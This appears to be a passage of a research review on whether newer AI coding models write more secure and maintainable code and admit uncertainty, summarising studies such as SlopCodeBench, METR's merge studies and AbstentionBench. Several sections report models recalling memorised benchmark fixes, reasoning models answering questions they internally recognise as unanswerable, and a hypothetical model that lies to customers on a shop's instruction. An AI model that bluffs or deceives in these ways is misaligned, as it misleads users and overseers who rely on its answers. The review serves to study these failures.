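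Differences of a few points mean little here. In April, Haynes put the uncertainty at two or three points or more, and rescoring can move a result by as much. Compagna's *OpenAI Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) first reported a secure score of 23.5% for that model, which rescoring lowered to 20.1%. The harness can make a larger difference. Compagna's *Claude Fable 5, take two* (2026) reported that Fable 5.0 scored 29% for secure code under Cursor, about ten points more than under Claude Code.

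### How much of the rise is recall?

A measure of how securely models write code should exclude fixes they recall from existing projects, because remembering Django's fix is little help with a new application. Recall is still fine in ordinary work, where someone who asks for Django's password function is better off with the published fix than with a new mistake.

*Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reports secure scores for three Claude models with and without recalled fixes. With them, Opus 5 leads with 46.4%, followed by Fable 5.1 with 41.3% and Fable 5.0 with 31.8%. Without them, Fable 5.1 leads with 37.4% (later corrected to 36.9%), followed by Opus 5 with 32.4% and Fable 5.0 with 19.6%. Recalled fixes therefore accounted for nearly a third of Opus 5's secure solutions, more than a third of Fable 5.0's, and about a tenth of Fable 5.1's.

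Excluding recalled fixes can also exaggerate progress, because a model that recalled a fix might have found it unaided. Fable 5.0's unaided score is probably between 19.6% and 31.8%, and Fable 5.1's between 37.4% and 41.3%. The real improvement could therefore be anywhere from 6 to 22 points, compared with 18 in the published scores.

This uncertainty matters less over a longer period. Even if all 28 of Opus 4.5's disqualified solutions had been secure and its own work, it would have scored 24% in February, 13 points below Fable 5.1's score in September.

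GPT-6 Astra provides the best evidence that the rise is more than recall. Compagna (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* that the checks flagged 16 of Astra's solutions and that a closer inspection cleared all of them. Even if all 16 were recalled, secure solutions, Astra's secure score would still be 25% without them, compared with 20% for GPT-5.6 Sol under the same harness.

However, the checks can only find recall that leaves a trace, such as a copied comment or an odd name. In 12 of Fable 5.1's 17 disqualified solutions, the model had recalled the structure of the fix and written it differently, which is harder to spot. The SusVibes tasks come from collections of fixes published in 2024, so the models tested in 2026 may have seen all of them in training. An unknown part of the rise may come from models applying remembered ideas without repeating a single line. A test on flaws that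 developers fixed after a model's training data ends would be much more convincing.

These scores have become hard to interpret, as the newest result shows. Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* describes Fable 5.2 as no more secure than Fable 5.1, since both scored 36.9% on security. But the company disqualified 63 of Fable 5.2's solutions because the model had recalled the fixes, which probably explains most of the fall in its functional score. Of the remaining working solutions, 57% are secure, compared with 42% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2 may well be the safer model, unless the fixes it recalled were for tasks on which it would otherwise have written insecure code.

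### Reading the project, reasoning and reviewing

Access to the whole project sometimes produces safer code. One task comes from Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices, which had let anyone on the network read its error log without logging in. Fable 5.1 spent 38 turns reading the project before it changed anything. Compagna attributes its success to noticing, during that reading, that files served by a certain route skip the login check. The agent then served the log by a route that requires a login. No other pairing had solved this task securely.

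Reading a project's existing code can also do harm, because that code may be insecure. Vechev (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, gave agents the same tasks with secure and insecure surrounding code. For new web backends, insecure surrounding code reduced the share of correct and secure solutions by 3.4% on average. For memory-critical code in C and C++ projects, the average gap between the secure and insecure settings reached 35.4%. When asked to explain their choices, the agents said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed code elsewhere in the project. Telling the agents to be careful reduced the copying but did not stop it.

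Reasoning for longer did not help either, according to a July 2026 study by Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report. The security company Checkmarx funded the study but said it neither designed the tests nor influenced the conclusions. Lagonsin reported in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (2026) that Kabanov tested two of Google's Gemini models (3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 200 tasks, some from SusVibes and others from CyberSecEval, a benchmark of short snippets.

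The models produced working code 83% to 95% of the time, and working code without the intended flaw 24% to 36% of the time. Asking them to reason harder did not improve security and halved the number of working solutions. Having the model first write a threat model, an account of the likely attacks and the defences against them, raised the share of code that was both working and free of the flaw to between 43% and 49%. A separate security review afterwards raised it to between 47% and 56%, but the extra checks used four to five times as much computing as writing the code alone.

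Lagonsin also writes that security has not kept pace with functionality, since an earlier generation of models produced working code only 44% to 61% of the time. But the article gives no secure score for that generation, so readers can't tell how much security improved. All four of Kabanov's models also came out before the largest gains in the Agent Security League.

### Applications that agents built from scratch

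Benchmarks test one feature at a time, but Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, examined complete applications that agents had built and people had put online. They searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for traces of Claude Code and of Lovable, a service that builds applications from descriptions. They kept projects that an agent started and in which agents made at least 90% of the recorded changes and wrote at least 90% of the lines. Of the 9,041 projects that remained, 984 were web applications that were online, and the researchers drew 200 of these at random.

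Two agents each audited every application with two sets of security instructions. They produced 11,150 reports. The researchers merged duplicates and dropped flaws that no AI had introduced, which left 2,125 candidates. Another agent then checked whether an attacker could reach each flaw and tried to build a harmless attack on the live site. Two of the authors independently reviewed the remaining 1,287 candidates and counted a vulnerability only if both judged it exploitable. To check for missed flaws, two outside researchers audited 20 of the applications themselves and found nothing new.

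Deng and colleagues confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities and rated 65.77% of them critical or high severity. Of the 200 applications, 182 (91.0%) had at least one. The most common kind, found in 64% of the applications, was broken access control, where the application fails to check whether someone may see or change something. The researchers trace the flaws to memory lapses, a preference for visible results and missing security knowledge.

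The 91% figure is easy to misread. A single flaw anywhere in a project is enough to count, and a typical project in the collection has about 8,000 lines of code. The study has no comparable group of applications written by people, and its authors warn against comparing their results directly with industry averages. Half of the projects also went from first change to last in little more than eight days, which leaves little time for review. The audit is good evidence about what happens when people publish an agent's work more or less unchanged. It is much weaker evidence about professional teams that review the code, and it can't show a trend because it covers only one point in time.

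In one part of the study, the researchers compared models on 70 of the vulnerabilities. They restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared and had agents redo the same work three times per model. GPT-5.6 Luna, the weakest of three related models, reintroduced the vulnerability in 39.5% of its runs. The mid-range model, Terra, did so in 25.7%. The strongest, Sol, did no better, with 55 vulnerable runs out of 210 compared with Terra's 54.

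## Does generated code become easier to maintain?

A security test can expose a weakness as soon as someone writes a program, but poor maintainability shows only when the program has to change. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve generated code, starts from the international quality standard ISO/IEC 25010 and divides maintainability into naming, structure, complexity, style, documentation and code smells (patterns that often signal later problems).

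The problem is older than language models. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) cites Lehman's laws of software evolution, which say that a program in use has to keep changing and tends to grow more complex as it changes, unless someone works to prevent it. Programmers call the extra work that a quick solution leaves for later "technical debt". Agents now often make many changes in a row to the same program, so debt from one change could hinder the next.

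### Programs that agents extend themselves

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has agents build programs and then keep extending them. It contains 36 problems, each with three to eight steps called checkpoints, 196 in all. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files for exact text or regular expressions. The second checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds patterns that match the structure of code, the fourth adds automatic fixes, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that builds Python-specific rules into the search at the first checkpoint has to undo them at the second.

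At each checkpoint the agent receives the new specification and its own files, with no record of the earlier conversation. The specification describes only the program's external behavior, so the agent chooses the internal design. The agent never sees the tests, which include all the tests from earlier checkpoints.

Orlanski and colleagues measure two kinds of decay. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already too complex. They start from cyclomatic complexity (CC), the number of independent paths through a function, which is roughly one plus its number of branching points. Each function *f* then gets a "mass" that also depends on its lines of source code (SLOC):

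$$\text{mass}(f)=\text{CC}(f)\times\sqrt{\text{SLOC}(f)}$$

$$\text{Erosion}=\frac{\text{total mass of functions with CC}>10}{\text{total mass of all functions}}$$

Take a small logging program with three functions.

| Function | CC | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the message | 2 | 9 | 6 |
| Write the entry | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Handle commands | 12 | 49 | 84 |

Only the command handler exceeds the threshold, so erosion is 84/106, or 79%. Suppose a user wants log entries in a second format. If the agent adds the new branches to the command handler, bringing it to a CC of 15 and 64 lines, erosion rises to 120/142, or 85%. If it writes a separate function with a CC of 3 and 16 lines, erosion falls to 84/118, or 71%. Both versions pass the same tests. But the threshold is a hard cutoff, so splitting the command handler into two functions with CCs of 6 and 7 would reduce erosion to zero.

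The other measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicated or that match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable used only once. A line that is both counts once:

$$\text{Verbosity}=\frac{|\text{flagged lines}\cup\text{duplicated lines}|}{\text{all lines}}$$

None of the 15 models passed every checkpoint of any problem. Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 built a command-line tool for managing computing resources. Over eight checkpoints, the tool's main function grew from 38 lines to 240, and its CC rose from 13 to 92. The agent first used a standard library to read the command's options, but by the end it had replaced the library with a handwritten loop in which seven options each had their own near-identical pair of branches.

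For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python repositories. Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in the repositories, while verbosity averaged 0.44 in the agents' code and 0.19 in the repositories. The verbosity comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents because many of the patterns counted as verbose are habits that people had noticed in agents' code. High verbosity can also be a design choice. The widely used library Transformers has a verbosity score of 0.45 because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models.

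Human-written code also gets worse over time. Erosion rose in 53% of the repositories and verbosity in 68%, which is not far below the agents' 75.5%. The paper also reports that agents' code erodes five times as fast per step, but the steps are hard to compare because an agent's step adds a whole feature to a young program, while a repository's step is the interval between two sampled commits (recorded changes).

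The comparison with human code differs for programs written in one go. *PROBE* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) tested six models on standalone programming problems in five languages. The models failed far more often on harder problems, but the gap in code quality between their programs and human ones did not widen in the same way. The decay in SlopCodeBench may therefore be due more to repeatedly extending the code than to the difficulty of the problems. *PROBE* covers older and mostly small models, such as GPT-4.1 mini and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen.

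### Newer releases and larger models

SlopCodeBench includes successive releases from several developers. The last column of this table gives the share of checkpoints where the program passed all tests, old and new.

| Model | Erosion | Verbosity | All tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 9.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 8.2% |
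| GPT-5.2 Codex | 0.73 | 0.50 | 9.7% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.46 | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 4.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 10.7% |

OpenAI's models improved a great deal on both measures, while Anthropic's improved on neither. Opus's small rise in erosion could be chance, since there are only 36 problems and scores vary widely between checkpoints, but GPT's fall is much too large to be chance. Functional skill and tidy structure do not have to improve together. Most of GPT's fall came between GPT-5.2 Codex and GPT-5.4, when the share of fully passed checkpoints rose by only one point. Moonshot's Kimi more than doubled its functional score while its code became slightly more eroded and more verbose.

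The harness also changed between releases, and *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* warns that harness updates alone can affect an agent's quality. Orlanski and colleagues ran Kimi K2.5 under three harnesses and got an erosion of 0.71 or 0.72 each time, which suggests the harness matters little here. But the benchmark's online leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, gives GLM 5.1 an erosion of 0.68 under one harness and 0.55 under another. Snorkel AI supplies training data and helped fund the benchmark. The leaderboard's verbosity scores are also lower than the paper's (0.30 instead of 0.43 for Opus 4.5), though the trends within the Opus and GPT series are the same. The leaderboard has no results for models newer than GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, so it can't show whether Anthropic's later models caught up.

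There is less evidence on size. GPT-5.4 Mini's erosion was 0.66, against 0.51 for GPT-5.4, so the smaller model wrote worse code. Wakamatsu, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *PreMaQ*, found something closer to the opposite with four open-weight models of 6.7 to 27 billion parameters on 2,695 short Python tasks. The average share of tests passed rose with size, from 53% to 82%. Meanwhile the Maintainability Index, an older measure on which higher is better, fell from 78 to 66 for working code. Its formula, before any negative result is set to zero, is

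$$\text{MI}=100\times\frac{171-5.2\ln(\text{HV})-0.23\,\text{CC}-16.2\ln(\text{LOC})}{171}$$

where LOC is the number of lines and HV, the Halstead volume, is another measure of size, calculated from the operators and operands in the code. Doubling the number of lines costs 6.6 points even if nothing else changes. The index therefore penalises length heavily, and a model that solves harder tasks will probably write longer programs.

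Task difficulty can't explain the whole fall. On HumanEval+, an easy set on which all four models passed at least 83% of the tests, the index for working code still fell from 75 to 69 between the smallest and largest models. But a score for the absence of code smells improved from 4.0 to 6.0 out of 10 on the same set, so whether the largest model's code was more maintainable depends on the metric. The four models come from three developers and differ in age and training, so size is only one of several possible causes.

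### Asking for cleaner code

Orlanski and colleagues also tested whether instructions help. Their standard prompt asks only for a program that meets the specification. An "anti-slop" prompt lists things to avoid, including oversized functions, heavy nesting and single-use variables. A third prompt tells the agent to plan first, write a simple solution and then tidy it up.

The anti-slop prompt reduced GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. GPT-5.4's erosion fell from 0.51 to 0.28. With the prompt, both models had lower erosion than the average human repository, although the repositories are often far larger than the agents' programs. The models must already be able to write tidier code than they do by default, since a short list of instructions was enough to produce these reductions.

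Code written with the anti-slop prompt started out better but still decayed at about the same rate. The exception was GPT-5.4, whose code improved from the first checkpoint to the last. The prompt also describes much of what the two metrics count, so good scores partly show that the model followed its instructions.

The tidier programs did not work better. With the anti-slop prompt, GPT-5.5 passed all tests at 9.2% of checkpoints, down from 14.8%, a difference of 11 checkpoints. Across the three models tested, the average drop was 2.4 percentage points. The two alternative prompts also raised costs by an average of 12%.

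### What maintainers would accept

Experienced programmers can judge qualities that no formula measures, such as whether a change fits the rest of a project. *Research Update* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared test results with this kind of review. METR gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the agent's solutions passed the human developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 solutions by hand and found that none was ready to merge into its project.

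Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and two were verbose, brittle or hard to read. One had a fault in its core function. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair each one. The original developers had spent an average of 1.3 hours per task, so the agent's work still saved time. The sample is tiny, and the reviewers did not maintain the projects themselves.

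A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), used actual maintainers, who review proposed changes (pull requests, or PRs) to a project. The issues came from SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of 500 real issues from Python projects, graded by tests. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 issues, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the AI acceptance rates by 68%.

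After this adjustment, the share of AI changes that maintainers would merge was 24 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests. Roughly half of the passing changes were not good enough to merge. Some were rejected for breaking other code or failing to solve the issue, which better tests could have caught, rather than for poor maintainability. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review.

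The study covers five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it offers some evidence of a trend. The merge rate rose more slowly than the test score, by 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. METR calls this weak evidence. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, among only the models that led the field when they were released.

Even a firm difference would not show that working changes had become worse. As with the security gap, it would also appear if maintainers kept accepting the same share of working changes. METR reports that most of the progress from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality.

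For later models, the best evidence comes from Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, which has 100 tasks from 12 open-source projects. Solutions that pass the functional checks are then checked for bloat, adherence to the project's conventions and how they compare with an expert's solution. The leaderboard's "basic" solve rate is the share of tasks where the solution passes the functional checks, and its "tasteful" solve rate is the share where it passes the quality checks too. Dividing the tasteful rate by the basic rate gives the share of working solutions that also pass the quality checks.

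| Model | Working | Working and good | Good share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 41.1% | 16.8% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.6% | 29.5% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.7% | 34.7% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.8% | 18.1% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 30.5% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.1% | 34.7% | 56% |

All of these models used the same harness. The three GPT models also shared a reasoning setting, as did Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Quality rose clearly in both families. Opus 4.8 solved slightly fewer tasks than Opus 4.7 but produced far more good solutions, so better functional performance doesn't explain its gain. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 mostly in functional performance, but it ran at a lower reasoning setting, which makes the two harder to compare.

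Two AI models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, judge style. Snorkel AI calibrated their thresholds against human reviewers, but they might still favour code that resembles their own. Scores have also changed over time, with Claude Fable 5's tasteful solve rate rising from 29.1% in Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* announcement to 34.7% on the later leaderboard. A five-point difference between models is therefore weak evidence that one is better, but the gains from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol and from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 are two or three times that size.

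A model's rank on functional tests is a poor guide to its taste. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) compares 11 models' scores on SWE-bench Verified with their scores on a benchmark of taste in long tasks. GPT-5.5 ranked eighth on SWE-bench Verified and second on the taste benchmark. Across the 11 models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.04 to 0.89, so the link could be almost absent or very strong.

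### Do the metrics predict the cost of later changes?

Erosion and verbosity matter only if they make later work harder. An early note on the *SlopCodeBench* project page reported that progress slowed as erosion accumulated, but added that "slop" was not a judgement of overall code quality. The paper's figures give little evidence that erosion slows agents down. In an appendix, Orlanski and colleagues correlate several measures of the code at one checkpoint with the pass rate and cost at the next.

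| Measure of the current code | Correlation with next pass rate | Correlation with next cost |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion | −0.018 | 0.167 |
| Duplicated share of lines | −0.042 | 0.114 |
| Highest CC of any function | −0.117 | 0.356 |
| Number of lines | −0.212 | 0.502 |

Erosion barely predicts whether the agent will pass the next checkpoint and only weakly predicts what the attempt will cost. Line count is a better predictor. In the prompting experiment, halving erosion likewise did not help agents at later checkpoints. However, the correlations cover only the next checkpoint, and they measure the cost to an agent. A tangled function might give a human reader far more trouble.

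Agents did worse as the programs grew. From the first checkpoint to the last, the average cost per checkpoint rose by a factor of 2.2, and the share of checkpoints at which the program passed the core tests fell from 65% to 36%. This might simply be because the later specifications were harder or the programs were larger. To find out whether the agent's own code made the results worse, someone would have to give an agent the same task twice, once with its own earlier code and once with good code written by humans.

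In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. Each agent attempted the second and third changes twice, starting once from the human developers' earlier work and once from its own. Five coding systems, each with two models (GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash), produced 1,996 such pairs.

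Agents completed the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code. The difference grew to 14 points when the tests for earlier changes also had to pass. But this was mostly because the agents' earlier code didn't work. In 68% of cases, it already failed some of the earlier tests, and the agents almost never repaired it. Only 1.9% of those cases ended with every test passing.

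In the other cases, the agent's earlier code had passed all its tests. If that code had been hard to maintain, agents should have done worse with it than with the developers' code. Excluding tasks that the earlier code had already solved, agents did 2.7 points better with it (95% interval −0.5 to 6.1). On tasks they solved from both starting points, they used about as many tokens with either. Pan and colleagues checked six properties of the earlier changes, including size and complexity, and none predicted when an agent's own code would hinder it.

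This is the strongest evidence against worrying about maintainability, at least when agents maintain the code. The debt that hurt the next agent was a functional failure, which a good test can detect and a reward can penalise. However, the developers' changes in the study were typically only 17 lines long, in a project of about 1,700 lines, and each sequence had only three changes. Debt that builds up over years in a large program could have different effects. Working code may also come from the tasks the agent understood best, where its design was probably better too.

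### If agents do the maintaining

METR raised the possibility in 2025 that standards for documentation and code quality might matter less for AI. An agent has more memorised knowledge than a person, a better short-term memory and lower labour costs, so it might be able to work with code that a human programmer would find too taxing. METR thought this somewhat unlikely, because the same standards seem useful to anyone as a project grows.

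The results from Pan and colleagues fit the first view for short sequences of small changes. They do not show what happens when people have to read the code, for example to approve a change or find out why a payment failed. Duplication can also remain dangerous when an agent maintains the code. An agent can quickly edit an unsafe logging line that appears in thirty places, but the program stays vulnerable if the agent misses one.

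Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026) plan a longer comparison in *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, but have published only the protocol. They will have agents redo past changes to established open-source projects, then compare how technical debt grows from one release to the next in the agents' versions and the human ones. Because they plan to measure debt with static analysis, the study will show whether the agents' code becomes more tangled, but not how much harder it is to change.

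## Do more capable models admit more readily what they do not know?

Honesty about uncertainty matters in any answer a model gives, unlike security and maintainability, which are properties of code. People often use the phrase for three distinct qualities: calibration (how well stated confidence matches the rate of right answers), abstention (declining to answer) and honesty in the narrow sense (not asserting what the model itself represents as false).

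A model can do well on calibration, abstention or honesty and badly on the other two. Suppose a model answers 100 history questions with 70% confidence each time and gets 70 right. It is perfectly calibrated on those questions, but it may still fail to abstain when it should. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks how much prednisone to give a dog on a prescription of 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. If the model answers "100 mg" instead of asking for the weight, it fails at abstention. The same model may also be dishonest. Suppose a shop instructs it to tell customers that a heater passed its safety test. If it tells them so, but says that the heater failed when someone asks neutrally, it is lying to the customers.

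### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards a guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, offers an explanation for bluffing. They argue that pretraining produces hallucinations, which they define as plausible falsehoods, and that later training fails to remove them because of the way people grade models.

Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it has not learned. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Their analysis compares producing a statement with judging whether a statement is valid. A model whose probabilities don't separate true birthdays from false ones will also produce false ones:

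$$\text{err}\;\geq\;2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{judge}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err<sub>judge</sub> is its error rate when someone uses its probabilities to sort an even mix of valid and erroneous statements. |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures miscalibration. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is tiny because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and pretraining pushes δ towards zero. A pretrained model that can't tell valid statements from erroneous ones must therefore make mistakes. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Vempala had proved a simpler version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

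The result applies only to calibrated pretrained models. A program that looked up a fixed list of answers and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate, and later training could in principle teach a model to behave more like that. Kalai and colleagues' account of why it hasn't comes down to four steps:

1. On many questions a model is unsure, but its best guess has some chance *p* of being right.
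2. Under right-or-wrong grading, that guess has an expected score of *p*, while "I don't know" always scores zero.
3. Most influential benchmarks grade in this way.
4. Developers train and choose models to do well on those benchmarks, so the models learn to guess.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers on a ten-point scale, and "I don't know" may still score lower than a passable answer that contains a hallucination. They conclude that adding a few special tests for hallucination won't help much while all the main tests favour guessing.

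Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in each question's instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score of a guess is then

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper gives 2, which is a slip, since the formula gives 3.) A guess that is 60% likely to be right has an expected score of +0.6 under plain grading, but 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 under this rule, so the model should abstain. With a threshold of 0.5, the penalty is 1 and the same guess is worth +0.2, so it should answer.

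Earlier versions of the American SAT already penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues also want the instructions to state the threshold, so that a single model can do best at every threshold, and they want mainstream tests such as SWE-bench to adopt the rule.

The last step of the argument is the weakest. A benchmark score is not a training reward, so developers can reward abstention however public benchmarks are scored, as *K2-Horizon* did with one of its specialist models. Kalai and colleagues also report no experiment in which changing the scoring made models guess less. Their argument shows that guessing raises scores, but not how much of the guessing in real models comes from that incentive.

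A second objection is that a penalty helps only if the model can estimate its own chances of being right. A model that is 90% confident but right 60% of the time would still answer at a threshold of 0.75 and lose points, although repeated losses in training might correct its overconfidence. The rule also penalizes all mistakes equally, so a wrong birthday loses as many points as a wrong dose. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a biography can contain one false sentence among many true ones. They defend the rule as a practical improvement on grading that makes no allowance for doubt. The rule doesn't address lying, since a model can know the right answer and still assert something else.

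### Questions that have no answer

AbstentionBench measures abstention on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some of these questions rest on a false premise, some have no agreed answer, and others leave out a necessary detail, such as a dog's weight. Kirichenko and colleagues made unanswerable mathematics and science problems by deleting everything before the final question in ordinary ones. An answer counts as an abstention if it expresses doubt or points out what is missing. A small language model grades the answers, and its grades matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

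The main score is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. A model that abstained on every question would score 100%, but Kirichenko and colleagues also checked for needless abstention and found little of it.

Model size made almost no difference to how often, on average, Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained. The comparison is fairly clean because all three models belong to the same release. Scores varied widely between datasets, from nearly perfect on one set of questions about things nobody knows to nearly zero on MediQ, a medical set.

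Training models to reason made abstention worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and found that abstention was 24% lower on average. It fell even on mathematics, where reasoning had improved accuracy. When one model's reasoning limit was raised eightfold, its accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed level on one mathematics set and fell on another. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results with more reasoning.

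Both reasoning models had learned mainly by imitating the written reasoning of stronger models, so they are only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, an openly documented model series with a saved version after each training stage, provides more direct evidence. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training generally made it abstain more often, except on questions with missing context. Reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward then made it abstain less often, as one would expect from Kalai and colleagues' argument.

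Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) studied that last stage by itself in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, all answerable, using the usual right-or-wrong reward. They then tested the models on three sets of unanswerable questions, one of which includes questions such as where all aliens are located. After training, no model refused more than 16% of the questions in any set, and most refused 0% to 2%. In some cases, refusal rates had fallen by more than 80%.

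Three of the four models could still learn to recognise unanswerable questions. Shi and colleagues repeated the training, but made a tenth of the problems unanswerable and rewarded "I don't know" on those. The three larger models then refused 70% to 99% of the unanswerable questions, including factual ones unlike anything in the training set. The smallest model refused at most 4% of the unanswerable mathematical questions. Accuracy on answerable problems fell by at most five points on four of the five test sets, and by three to ten points on the fifth, which has only 40 problems.

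Some models appear to detect that a question cannot be answered and then answer it anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models often express doubt while reasoning but still finish with a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to say when a problem is unsolvable. Describing when to abstain in a system prompt (standing instructions given before the user's question) also raised scores on AbstentionBench. As with the anti-slop prompt for code, the instruction brought out behaviour that the models did not show by default.

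On this evidence, larger models abstain on unanswerable questions about as often as smaller ones, and models trained for reasoning abstain less often. But the models in both studies date from early 2025 or before. Developers have since had time to add unanswerable questions to their training, so these results are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

### Facts that a model has not learned

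Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models, has tested newer models on factual knowledge with AA-Omniscience. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version of the test, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software, each with a short, definite answer. The models can't search the web. They are told to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

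The index is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Partly correct answers and abstentions count as zero. This is the rule from Kalai and colleagues with a threshold of 0.5, except that the instructions don't state the threshold. A second measure, the hallucination rate, is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partly correct answers and abstentions.

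At launch, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. A model that abstained on every question would have scored zero and come fourth. GPT-5 was correct on 39% of questions, but its hallucination rate was 81%, so it was wrong on about 49% and its index was about −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku was correct on only 16%, but it was more reliable than GPT-5, with a hallucination rate of 26% and an index of about −6.

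Scores have risen quickly since then. On the original questions, the top score reported by Artificial Analysis rose from 33 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) to 43 (Claude Fable 5) and then to 44 (GPT-6 Astra). In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy. On the newest version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

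A model can raise its index by answering more questions correctly or by guessing less when it doesn't know the answer. The table shows these two effects separately. DeepLearning.AI's *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks* gives the figures for Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.5. Where a source gives only two of the four numbers, the other two are calculated from the definitions and are approximate.

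| Model | Index | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Original questions* | | | | |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 5 | 36% | 31% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 43% | 33% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 37 | 61% | 24% | 62% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 43 | 65% | 22% | 63% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 43 | 67% | 24% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | −10 | 39% | 49% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20 | 57% | 37% | 86% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 14 | 54% | 40% | 88% |
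| *Version 1.1* | | | | |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 68% | 22% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | 59% | 5% | 11% |

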